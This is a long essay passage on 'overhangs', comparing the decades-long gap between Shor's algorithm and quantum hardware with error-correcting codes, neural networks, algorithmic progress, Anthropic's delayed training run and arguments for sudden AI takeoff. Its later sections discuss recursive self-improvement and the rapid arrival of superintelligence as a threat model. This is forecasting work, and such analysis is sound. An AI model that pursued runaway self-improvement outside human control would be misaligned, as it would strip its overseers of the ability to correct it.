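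The second event involved cryptography in daily use. In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly told the US government. They are restricting access to the findings and withholding the methods and the exact dates they found them. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so outsiders may find the same weaknesses independently.

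Neither company has said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US officials described the threat as coming "alongside" existing concerns about quantum computing, which suggests that an attack would not need one. Soghoian reports that the software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the target may be 256-bit elliptic curves, and that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one widely used curve was "broken". Cryptographers use that word even for attacks that nobody could yet carry out. Neither company has confirmed any of this.

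Soghoian objects to leaving the public with only hints. Administrators who don't know which algorithms are weak can't decide what to replace first, and some are panicking. But naming the algorithm would show every capable attacker where to look, and the HAWK attack took only 60 hours. According to the NSA statement of 2 December, there is no immediate and widespread threat, which gives the companies some time, but outsiders don't know how much.

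### Whether the warning removed the jump

A warning cannot stop the factoring record from jumping, but it can limit the damage if people change their keys in time. The events of December 2026 are an early test of this, though the threat was not the one people had prepared for.

The preparations helped a good deal. Tested standards based on different mathematics already existed when the weaknesses came to light, and most visitors to Cloudflare's network were using one. Browsers generally combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Without three decades of worry about quantum computers, engineers would have had to start looking for a replacement that month. Willison (2026) quotes the view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since cryptographers are choosing new ones anyway.

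The replacements may not be secure, since a lattice method could fail as HAWK did. Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 have not brought such a failure close. According to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy.

The response was slow. NIST opened its competition 22 years after Shor's discovery and published standards after 30. Some of that delay was sensible, because a standard chosen in a hurry might have been another SIKE. It is harder to excuse the companies that had planned to finish in several years, then cut their schedules sharply within days of the December announcements. Either the old schedules reflected low priority rather than technical limits, or the new ones are too optimistic. Soghoian fears the second, and compares the coming rush to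 the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. A warning without a date seems to have been enough to get research funded, but not to get most organisations to replace working systems.

Three risks remain. If Gidney is right, there is at least a one in ten chance that a code-breaking machine will exist before US agencies are due to finish replacing signatures on their most important systems. Old devices that cannot accept new keys will stay vulnerable until someone throws them away. Nothing anyone does now will stop the first code-breaking machine from decrypting traffic that eavesdroppers have already recorded.

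## Ideas that waited for hardware, in AI and elsewhere

Shor's algorithm was discovered before there was hardware that could run it. In writing about AI, "overhang" has nearly always meant the reverse, that enough computing power exists before anyone has the idea needed to use it. Examples like Shor's are harder to find. The best one outside quantum computing comes from telecommunications, where a method of correcting errors went almost unused for thirty years. Neural networks are the main candidate in AI, but faster chips were only part of what they lacked.

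### Computers waiting for software

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if software turned out to be the hard part of human-level AI, computers would keep getting cheaper until somebody solved it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the resulting surplus of computing power a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* applies the term whenever new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently. The entry gives two reasons to expect such algorithms. First, chess programs and IBM's quiz-playing Watson used extra computing power mainly to search deeper or do more in parallel, which is probably not the best use of it. Second, the brain did not evolve for the purposes of AI, so programmers may well find more efficient methods than the brain's.

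*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), which Muehlhauser wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggests that once the software existed, people could copy it across all the cheap hardware, and AIs might soon outnumber humans. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the software arrives 20 years after hardware could first have run it, the price of hardware for one copy at the start of that period would buy enough for 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, copies at the end.

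Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, discussed a "hardware overhang" and also a "content overhang", the stock of text and other data that a new AI could absorb quickly. In an online reading group on the book (*Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*), a contributor replied that both overhangs had probably been used up already and that each could happen only once. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that any promising AI would already be running on about as much hardware as its makers could get, because they would forgo profit by using less.

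That objection has held up well for training, since AI companies now buy enormous numbers of chips, but it is weaker against the argument about copies. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it once, so the chips that trained it can run many copies as soon as training ends, even if none of those chips was ever idle.

Shor's algorithm has no such stock of machines to run on. The first quantum computer large enough to break RSA-2048 will probably be the only one when it starts working.

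### A search for other examples

Jeffrey Heninger surveyed past technologies for AI Impacts in 2023 and found no good example of catch-up growth. He used 135 cost and production records from a public database and the group's own 21 case studies of sudden progress. He looked for graphs with a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found one, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery.

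The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very rapidly for two years before stalling again, but it never quite returned to its 1920 to 1940 trend. Heninger doubts that we can learn much about important technologies from this case. Even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

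The graph for optical cables had almost exactly the right shape, but Heninger set it aside because the pause had a technical cause. Most generations of cable needed one significant design change, but the fourth needed three that worked only in combination, so it came later than the trend implied and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow growth, as one design approached its limits, and fast growth after a new design appeared.

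Heninger required an outside cause because he wanted to know what would happen after a government banned AI progress and then lifted the ban. Shor's algorithm would not meet this requirement, because no law or war has kept quantum computers small. The optical cables he excluded are a closer parallel, because a code-breaking machine also needs several things at once, including accurate gates, many qubits and a fast enough decoder. Improving one of these does little until the others are good enough.

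His explanations for the lack of examples are also mostly about bans. Governments rarely lift a temporary ban completely. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them the following year under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not return. AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors, so a ban on AI progress would probably slow improvement in the chips that are supposed to pile up. None of this would hold back a technology whose missing part was just hard to build.

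Several readers thought Heninger's answer, "No", was too strong for his own evidence. Some considered the land speed record a good example. Others said the same of nuclear power, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that almost nobody has built. Heninger had used nuclear power to argue the opposite. He pointed out that even its enthusiasts expect looser rules to cut building costs by only about a factor of ten. If they believed in full catch-up growth, they would extend the 1960s decline in costs to the present and expect costs to fall by a factor of about a million.

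Another reader proposed the US Navy as an example. Treaties limited warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then went from seven large aircraft carriers to more than thirty in a few years. Heninger found figures for total tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. Some of the figures also appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. The war is enough to explain the buildup, since a country at war builds ships whether or not a treaty has held it back.

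A more basic objection was that every invention lacks something until it works. Aluminium is available and flying cars are not, for example, but nobody calls that an aluminium overhang. This is a fair reason not to use the word too freely. It is most useful when one input is clearly ready and another, which can be named, is clearly missing. Shor's algorithm has met these conditions since about 2002, when the literature described how to build the machine. Before that, theorists had not yet worked out part of the idea.

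### Gallager's codes

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel can carry messages with almost no errors up to a certain rate, but the proof gave no practical code. Robert Gallager proposed one family of codes in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT, and published it as a paper in 1962 and a book in 1963. Each code adds extra bits to a message so that certain small groups of bits always contain an even number of 1s. Gallager called them low-density parity-check codes because each check, which tests whether one group has an even number of 1s, involves only a few bits however long the message is.

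A small example has six bits and three checks. Bits 1, 2 and 4 must contain an even number of 1s, and so must bits 2, 3 and 5, and bits 1, 3 and 6. The string 101110 passes all three checks. If noise flips the second bit, the receiver gets 111110, and the first two checks fail while the third passes. Only bit 2 belongs to both failed checks, so the decoder flips it back. With longer codes and more errors, the decoder repeats this process many times. In Gallager's better version, it also keeps a probability for each bit, and in every round it uses the checks to revise the probabilities of some bits based on those of others.

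All this arithmetic was too much for the computers of the time. Gallager could simulate codes of about 500 bits, but the codes come close to Shannon's limit only when the blocks are much longer. A modern satellite television standard uses blocks of 64,800 bits. If each bit takes part in three checks and the decoder runs for 30 rounds, that is

64,800 × 3 × 30 ≈ 5.8 million updates per block

At 50 million bits a second, the decoder receives about 770 blocks and must make some 4.5 billion updates every second. No computer in 1963 could have made a thousandth as many updates per second.

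Engineers turned to other codes and mostly forgot Gallager's. Michael Tanner extended the idea in 1981 but attracted little attention. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues in France announced turbo codes, which also pass probabilities back and forth between simple decoders and came surprisingly close to Shannon's limit. David MacKay and Radford Neal rediscovered Gallager's codes in the mid-1990s and showed that they performed about as well. By 2001 other researchers had designed a version whose theoretical performance was within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, or about a tenth of one per cent in power. Gallager's codes entered the satellite television standard in 2003, and later Wi-Fi and 5G phones.

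This was an insight overhang for much of those thirty years, but probably not all of them. A chip that could run a turbo decoder in 1993 could have run one of Gallager's decoders of similar size. By then the hardware was ready but engineers had forgotten the idea, so the last few years were a hardware overhang. Even a published idea can be forgotten, though Shor's algorithm is too famous for that to happen.

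Whether the effect came as a jump depends, as usual, on the measure. One natural choice is how much more power a transmitter needs than Shannon's minimum. Without any code the figure is roughly nine times, or 9.5 decibels. By the early 1990s the usual codes had brought it down to about twice, or 3 decibels, and turbo codes cut it to about 1.2 times, or 0.7 decibels. As a very rough calculation:

1948 to 1993: 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 decibels in 45 years, or 0.14 a year
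Turbo codes: 3 − 0.7 = 2.3 decibels, or about 16 years of progress

AI Impacts would call that moderate. The true figure is probably smaller, since NASA had already built an expensive decoder for the Galileo space probe that came closer to the limit than the usual codes.

Turbo codes, a rival to Gallager's codes, produced whatever jump there was. By the time engineers returned to Gallager's codes, less than a decibel was left to gain, and the codes then spread slowly, one technical standard after another. Shor's algorithm could also be beaten by a rival if the weaknesses announced in December 2026 turn out to affect RSA.

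Gallager's idea is also used in quantum computing. Some estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 are below 100,000 because they rely on high-rate quantum versions of his codes, called quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes.

### Neural networks and chips made for games

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Training means changing the weights so that the output gets closer to the right answer. Backpropagation finds the effect of every weight with one run forwards and one pass backwards, which together take about as much computation as three ordinary runs. Altering one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take 60 million runs for a single small adjustment to a network with 60 million weights. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics underlying backpropagation in 1970, and David Rumelhart,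 Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986.

The other main idea that waited for hardware was the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image and so reuses a few weights many times. Kunihiko Fukushima described an early version in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one by backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. By the late 1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to read cheques. Unlike Shor's algorithm, small neural networks were already useful on the hardware of their time.

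The ideas worked on a larger scale in 2012, in an annual contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Programs got five guesses for each photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* puts the best error rate in the first contest, in 2010, at 28.2%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto mislabelled only 16.4% in 2012, while every other entry that year got at least 25% wrong. The network became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Hinton.

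AlexNet's margin astonished people in the field, but AI Impacts did not find a discontinuity of more than ten years. The best entry in 2011 had an error rate of about 25.8%, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet improved the record by another 9.4 points, which is nearly four years of progress at that rate. It did so in one year, so the jump was about three years. Two contests are weak evidence for a trend, but the estimated rate would have to be too high by a factor of three or so for the jump to qualify for AI Impacts' list.

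AlexNet was much larger than its predecessors. LeCun's best-known network, from 1998, had about 60,000 weights and was trained on 60,000 small images of digits. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million photographs in five or six days, using two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. On processors a hundred times slower, the same run would have taken about a year and a half.

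In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues came close to testing how much of this success came from ideas already published in the 1980s. They used plain backpropagation on a graphics card to train an ordinary network, without convolutions, on many distorted copies of the usual digits. It misread 0.35% of the test digits, beating the previous record of about 0.4%. Old ideas and new chips were therefore enough to set a record on a familiar task, but with so few errors left to remove, the experiment could not have shown a large gain.

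AlexNet also needed changes to the network's design and training. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the smooth function that earlier networks applied at each unit with a simpler one that outputs zero for negative inputs, which made a smaller test network learn six times as fast. They also used dropout, a new technique that randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training. Without it, the network memorised its training photographs instead of learning from them. Their smaller refinements each lowered the error rate by about a percentage point or less. All these additions were modest compared with backpropagation, but the network might have failed without the simpler function and dropout.

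Deep learning also needed large datasets. Fei-Fei Li began assembling ImageNet against the advice of colleagues and released it in 2009. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an interview in which Li said, "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data." Most researchers worked with small datasets and doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from a vast one. ImageNet received little attention for its first couple of years.

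So AlexNet depended on at least three things that arrived late: fast chips that researchers could easily program (available from around 2007), a large set of labelled photographs, and a few new techniques. A researcher who had the chips in 1995 would still have lacked the photographs. AlexNet supports the claim that an old idea can be far more powerful than its small-scale results suggest, but it is a weaker example of a finished idea that needed only hardware.

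In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors did this slowly, while graphics processors did it well because drawing the scenes in a game takes similar arithmetic. Hooker gives the example of a team from Google and Stanford that in 2012 used 16,000 ordinary processor cores, on 1,000 machines, to train a network that learned to recognise cats among other things. A year later, researchers using graphics processors could train a network of that size on three machines.

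Neural network researchers got those chips as a by-product of the games industry, and in 2005 few people would have thought to look for the future of AI in sales of graphics cards. Builders of quantum computers have no comparable industry to borrow from, and code-breaking has been one of the reasons for funding their work from the start. This makes it easier to see when hardware for Shor's algorithm is getting close, because outsiders can follow the machines' progress and compare them with published requirements.

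Hooker worries more broadly that today's chips suit today's networks so well that researchers can hardly afford to try anything else. If so, there may be other good ideas whose poor early results are due more to the hardware than to the ideas themselves. Nobody can count the ideas still waiting for suitable hardware, though historians can name the ones that eventually succeeded.

### Gains that grow with the machine

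Some AI methods have an advantage that grows with computing power. Shor's algorithm is an extreme case, since it has no advantage in factoring a number like 15 but would save an enormous amount of computation in factoring RSA-2048. If many advances in AI behave like this, part of each new method's value can't be realised until someone builds a larger data centre.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast methods had improved by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of past language models. They concluded that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They also tested whether the gains grew with the size of the training run, but the effect was so small that they left it out of their main model.

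Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) came to a very different view through experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together gave a predicted total of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9, because some improvements do much the same job as others. Including estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested still left the total below 100, far short of 22,000.

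Gundlach and colleagues then compared how two kinds of network improve as they grow. The older kind, the LSTM, dates from 1997 and reads text one word at a time, carrying a summary of what came before. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets every word draw directly on the others and suits graphics processors much better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves to the largest training runs of 2023 gave the following gains.

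| Change | Reduction in computation at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Other tested or estimated improvements | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic measure. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data or from many small improvements that nobody has measured.

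An invented example shows how a gain can grow in this way. Suppose an old method needs C operations to reach some level of accuracy, and a new one needs 100 × C^0.8. At C = 10¹⁰ the two are equal. At 10¹⁵ the new method needs a tenth as many operations as the old one, and at 10²⁰ it needs a hundredth. Below 10¹⁰ it needs more, so a researcher with a small computer would sensibly discard it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and point out that limits on computing power could prevent researchers from discovering good methods as well as from using them.

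The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The team's transformers had at most 29 million weights, fewer than AlexNet had in 2012. The curves start at 10¹⁶ operations, and the 2023 figure lies at about a million times that, so a small error in the slope changes the answer considerably. However, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress when the team varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. They also admit that nobody has spent years learning to train very large LSTMs, as people have with transformers, so the LSTM may look worse than it should. They ran no experiments on data, which Patel and Han argued in September 2026 is now the main source of progress in this kind of training.

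The disagreement with Ho and colleagues may come from the historical record. Developers' training budgets grew about fourfold a year, so the newest methods nearly always appeared in the largest runs. This makes it hard to tell statistically whether a method improved with time or with size. Experiments can separate the two, which is a reason to trust them more on this question, though only for the small models the team could afford to train.

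*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) turns the finding into a simple formula. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. In that case a hundredfold improvement in algorithms raises capability a hundredfold at once. The paper's extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min means the smaller of the two. Take A = 10 and T = 10, which gives 100. If researchers suddenly raise A to 1,000, the smaller number is still 10 and capability stays at 100. The other 990 units of better algorithms are an insight overhang. When T later rises to 100, capability becomes 100 × 100, or 10,000. A tenfold increase in hardware has then produced a hundredfold gain, where it would have produced only a tenfold one if A had stayed at 10.

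In this formula, each increase in hardware has a larger effect when there is a stock of unused ideas, but a sudden leap would still need a sudden increase in T, for example if a government gave one developer several companies' data centres.

The paper also offers a less dramatic explanation. AI methods may favour large machines because developers expected larger machines every year and looked for methods that would suit them. If computing power had stopped growing, the same researchers might have found better methods for small machines. If so, the stock of ideas waiting for hardware is partly a result of the hardware's growth, and it would stop building up soon after that growth stopped.

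Transformers did not have to wait long for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they already cut the computation needed about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, the year they appeared, and developers gained more as they built larger systems. Nobody gained anything comparable from Shor's algorithm in its first thirty-two years.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

A test of the reverse case, in which a developer holds back while hardware and knowledge accumulate, began in November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment,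 and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will have much less effect than that. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he considers this a slight underestimate. On these figures, Anthropic would make up about 94% of the six weeks lost.

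The main reason is presumably that only the large run has stopped, while the company's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments, so the January run will start with better methods than a November run would have had. Lifland's other estimates fit this explanation.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
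|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait sets developers back more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the research itself. Lifland describes the estimates in the table as highly uncertain. They assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

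Heninger's reasons for doubting catch-up growth hardly apply here. The delay is short and has a planned end, Anthropic imposed it on itself, and there is no sign that investors will leave or chipmakers will slow down because of it. A nearly full recovery is therefore plausible, but it would be little evidence of what would happen after a five-year ban across the whole industry. It also would not count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

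The estimate may not account for Anthropic also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Unlike a late start to one training run, that move would slow the improvement of Anthropic's algorithms. It will be hard to tell afterwards who was right, because nobody can compare the model Anthropic trains in January with the one it would have trained in November.

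Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He thinks the agreement would have to slow development for many years. Such a slowdown would have to cover research and computing power as well as the largest training runs, or most of the delay could disappear in the same way.

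## The argument from Shor's algorithm to sudden jumps in AI

The long wait for a machine that can run Shor's algorithm suggests an argument about AI:

1. A capability needs both an idea and hardware that can run it.
2. Either one can get far ahead of the other.
3. When the missing one arrives, the capability that was waiting for it appears quickly.
4. AI has some capability waiting in this way, or will have.

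If all four premises are true, AI may improve suddenly. Several writers have argued for parts of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to the full argument in his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, where he wrote that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting AI right could produce "a huge, discontinuous jolt". *Superintelligence 6*, the discussion of Bostrom's book mentioned earlier, includes the possibility that AI becomes very easy to improve once somebody finds "a single last key insight" and everything else is ready. Neither starts from Shor's algorithm. Aaronson has compared quantum computing with AI to defend the long wait for quantum computers, not to predict a jump in AI.

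### An idea and a machine can be decades apart

Shor's algorithm is good evidence that a capability can need both an algorithm and hardware, and that one can arrive decades before the other. AI methods depend less strictly on hardware. Shor's algorithm breaks no keys without a large quantum computer, whereas most AI methods do something useful on a small computer and more on a large one.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky describes this looser dependence, in which a better algorithm and extra hardware each make the other more valuable. He compares it to an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything a company does by 1%. If that adds 1% to the company's value, a $10 million company gains only $100,000, less than it spent, while a $1 billion company gains $10 million.

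Aaronson's comparison comes from a 2024 talk, *Quantum Computing: Between Hope and Hype*, which he gave after two years of working on AI safety at OpenAI. In AI, he said, "practice is wildly ahead of theory", while in quantum computing practice still lags behind the theory of the mid-1990s. But "theory" means different things in the two fields. In quantum computing it includes the algorithm itself, which nobody can yet run at a useful size. In AI it mostly means an explanation of why systems that already run work so well. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI has a hardware overhang, the reverse of Shor's case. A good explanation might lead to much better algorithms, but Aaronson's remark is not evidence that it would.

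He also gives neural networks as an example of sound ideas that waited decades for hardware. As the previous section showed, hardware was only part of what they lacked.

### Whether the waiting capability would appear quickly

Nobody has tested this part of the argument on Shor's algorithm, because no quantum computer is yet large enough to break real codes with it. Hardware usually improves gradually, so a capability that is waiting for hardware should improve gradually too. A sudden jump requires a threshold below which the machine is useless for the task, and it will surprise people more if smaller machines have had no other use. Code-breaking nearly meets both conditions, but even there a few years would probably pass between a convincing demonstration and an attack on RSA-2048.

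A sudden jump looks less likely in AI than in code-breaking. Half of a private key is worth little to most attackers, but a program that can do half of an accountant's work is worth a lot of money, and its makers will sell it.

People who expect a jump therefore look for a threshold in AI itself. Yudkowsky usually compares AI to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to k further improvements on average. One improvement then leads to a total of two, counting itself, if k is 0.5, ten if k is 0.9, and a thousand if k is 0.999. If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that a developer might push an AI past this point just by running it on far more computers, as physicists make a pile critical by adding identical bricks of uranium. He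 saw very little way to estimate how likely this was.

A threshold of this kind does not determine how fast things happen after it. Compare k = 0.999 with k = 1.001:

| Rounds of improvement | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 times the starting rate | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | about 1/22,000 | about 22,000 times |

The gap becomes enormous only after thousands of rounds. Ten thousand rounds take about a week if each lasts a minute, or about 27 years if each lasts a day. In an atomic bomb, a round takes about ten billionths of a second. In AI research, a round includes experiments and sometimes a new training run, so it can take days or months. A sudden jump would need k well above 1 or very short rounds.

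### Waiting for hardware and waiting for ideas

New hardware takes years to build, and outsiders can watch it improve. Aaronson recalls that in the late 1990s, physicists could publish in a leading journal if they made a two-qubit gate that worked half the time. By 2024, several groups had reported gates that worked 99.9% of the time. Anyone could have plotted this 500-fold fall in the error rate, which amounts to about nine halvings in 26 years. Even a laboratory working in secret would need years of engineering to go from a hundred qubits to a million.

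Watching the hardware is most useful when people also have estimates of how much of it an attack requires. Aaronson has moved towards the view that theorists should keep publishing those estimates.

When the missing piece is an algorithm rather than hardware, nobody can plot progress towards it, and the computers to run it may already be in use when somebody finds it. A model took 60 hours to find the attack on HAWK, and ordinary computers could have carried it out against the smallest version in minutes. Sixteen days after the previous factoring record, adapted software running on idle graphics processors factored RSA-896.

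These examples are about code-breaking, where a new method works as soon as someone has programmed it. A new idea in AI can take longer to have its full effect. If it is a better way to use an existing model, developers can try it the same afternoon. If it is a better way to train models, they have to train a new one, which may take weeks or months and requires taking chips away from other work. The first version of a new method also tends to be poor. Still, this is much faster than inventing and manufacturing a new kind of computer.

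Shor's algorithm is an example of an insight overhang, where the method exists before the hardware. The people who worry most about a jump in AI have usually had a hardware overhang in mind, where the hardware exists before the method. This difference weakens the argument from Shor's algorithm to AI, because an insight overhang is more visible and less likely to end suddenly. The algorithm shows that a method and its hardware can arrive decades apart, but it is evidence about hardware overhangs only by analogy.

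### Other differences between the two cases

Shor's algorithm solves exactly specified problems. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, and theorists can estimate how many qubits and operations breaking RSA-2048 would take. General intelligence has no such specification because it consists of many abilities. AI Impacts points out that people differ in skill and that the gap between people and machines varies by task. AI will therefore overtake different people at different tasks at different times, which makes a single threshold less likely.

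A sudden advance would matter more if it were broad than if it were narrow. Even a large quantum computer would be specialised. Aaronson's list of practical problems with a known, enormous quantum speed-up has hardly changed since 1998. It consists of simulating quantum systems, as in chemistry, and breaking public-key codes. For most other problems, a quantum computer would typically search a trillion possibilities in about a million steps, a gain that slow quantum hardware could easily cancel out.

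The two fields also differ in how researchers find out what an idea is worth. Shor could prove on paper how the number of steps grows with the size of the number being factored, decades before anyone could run the algorithm. Machine-learning researchers have to try a method, and they often disagree about its value even afterwards. Ho and colleagues, for example, disagree with Gundlach and colleagues about the past decade of language models. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach's team at MIT FutureTech, suggests that what looks like progress in algorithms may be driven by growth in computing power.

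If specialists cannot agree on how much past ideas contributed, nobody can calculate how much capability the next one could unlock. That makes it hard to justify a confident prediction of a jump, or to rule one out.

Finally, AI developers already own an enormous stock of chips that can run many different programs, while no code-breaking quantum computer exists. But these chips only help with ideas that suit them, and an AI method that needed a new kind of processor would have to wait for it, much as Shor's algorithm has.

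### Whether AI has capability in store

The history of quantum computing cannot show that AI has unused capability that only needs a new idea. AI Impacts considers two possibilities. Researchers may already have the one main algorithm that general intelligence needs, in which case they mostly need enough hardware, and the traditional expectation is gradual progress. Or they may not have found it yet, in which case finding it might cause a jump. The group is unconvinced by the second possibility, because people have invented many simple things and few caused jumps. It would change its mind if it had both strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

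A forum post called *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* tries to show by elimination that AI lacks only ideas. It says that the internet holds more data than a person's genes and lifetime experience combined, that existing hardware is sufficient, and that the brain's core learning method would probably fit in a handful of scientific papers. The hardware claim, which the author admits is controversial, is the weak step, because developers have since gained a great deal by running related methods on more chips.

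Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes a much more detailed case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but that a different algorithm resembling the brain's will. He points out that the brain's outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and that the plan for the whole brain fits into a fairly small genome. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, unmodified. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found. He answers the objection that somebody would have found it already by saying that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover.

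He guesses that an AI built this way would need less than a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, from that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new method would take about 2 × 10²²:

10 H100 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second = 10¹⁶ a second
2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

A data centre with 100,000 such chips could do 10,000 of these training runs at once. If Byrnes is right, AI already has a very large hardware overhang. He expects the new method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, with no more than about 30 person-years of research.

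A language model is useful early because it learns by imitating what people have written. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, and that few people would notice or pay for it until it could do things that language models can't. Small quantum computers have the same problem, because ordinary computers already factor small numbers easily. But a strong existing technology also leaves less room for a jump. When ordinary computers raised the factoring record to 896 bits, they narrowed the gap between the record and RSA-2048, and every improvement in language models likewise reduces the size of the jump a rival could make.

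In the best reply, a long comment under Byrnes's post, the commenter expects a weaker and less efficient version of the new method to come first. Developers would run it on their largest clusters and combine it with language models or add some imitation learning to make it useful sooner. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody with far more computing power would have trained a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

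The commenter also uses programs that play the board game Go to estimate how much computation separates a skilled human level from a strongly superhuman one. A skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the average player and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above, a gap of 5.5. The commenter estimates from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, that ten times the computation adds 2 to 4 standard deviations, but expects it to add only about 1.2 for AI that is matching top human experts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of how long better methods take to halve the computation that language models need: 6, 7½ and 8 months. The table uses the middle one.

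| Gain from ten times the computation | Extra computation to cross the gap | Time for better methods to save that much |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 2.9 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 5.7 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 9.5 years |

A developer that can rent more chips does not have to wait for better methods. One that reached a skilled human level on ten chips could get 24 times as many within days, or even 560 times as many, but one that reached it on the world's largest cluster could not. So the disagreement depends heavily on how much hardware developers use for the early versions. AI Impacts, like the critic of Bostrom's book in the previous section, doubts that developers would wait until the end to make cheap gains by adding chips.

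Byrnes responds to the last column by arguing that the steady gains in language models depend on their need for huge amounts of data and computation, and would not carry over to a brain-like AI. He also asks what could keep such an AI at a middling level once it worked. The commenter answers that early versions could be inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, and removing that waste would take a while. A gradual transition seems more likely than a near-instant one, because most technologies have developed gradually, but this is a judgement about an algorithm that nobody has seen.

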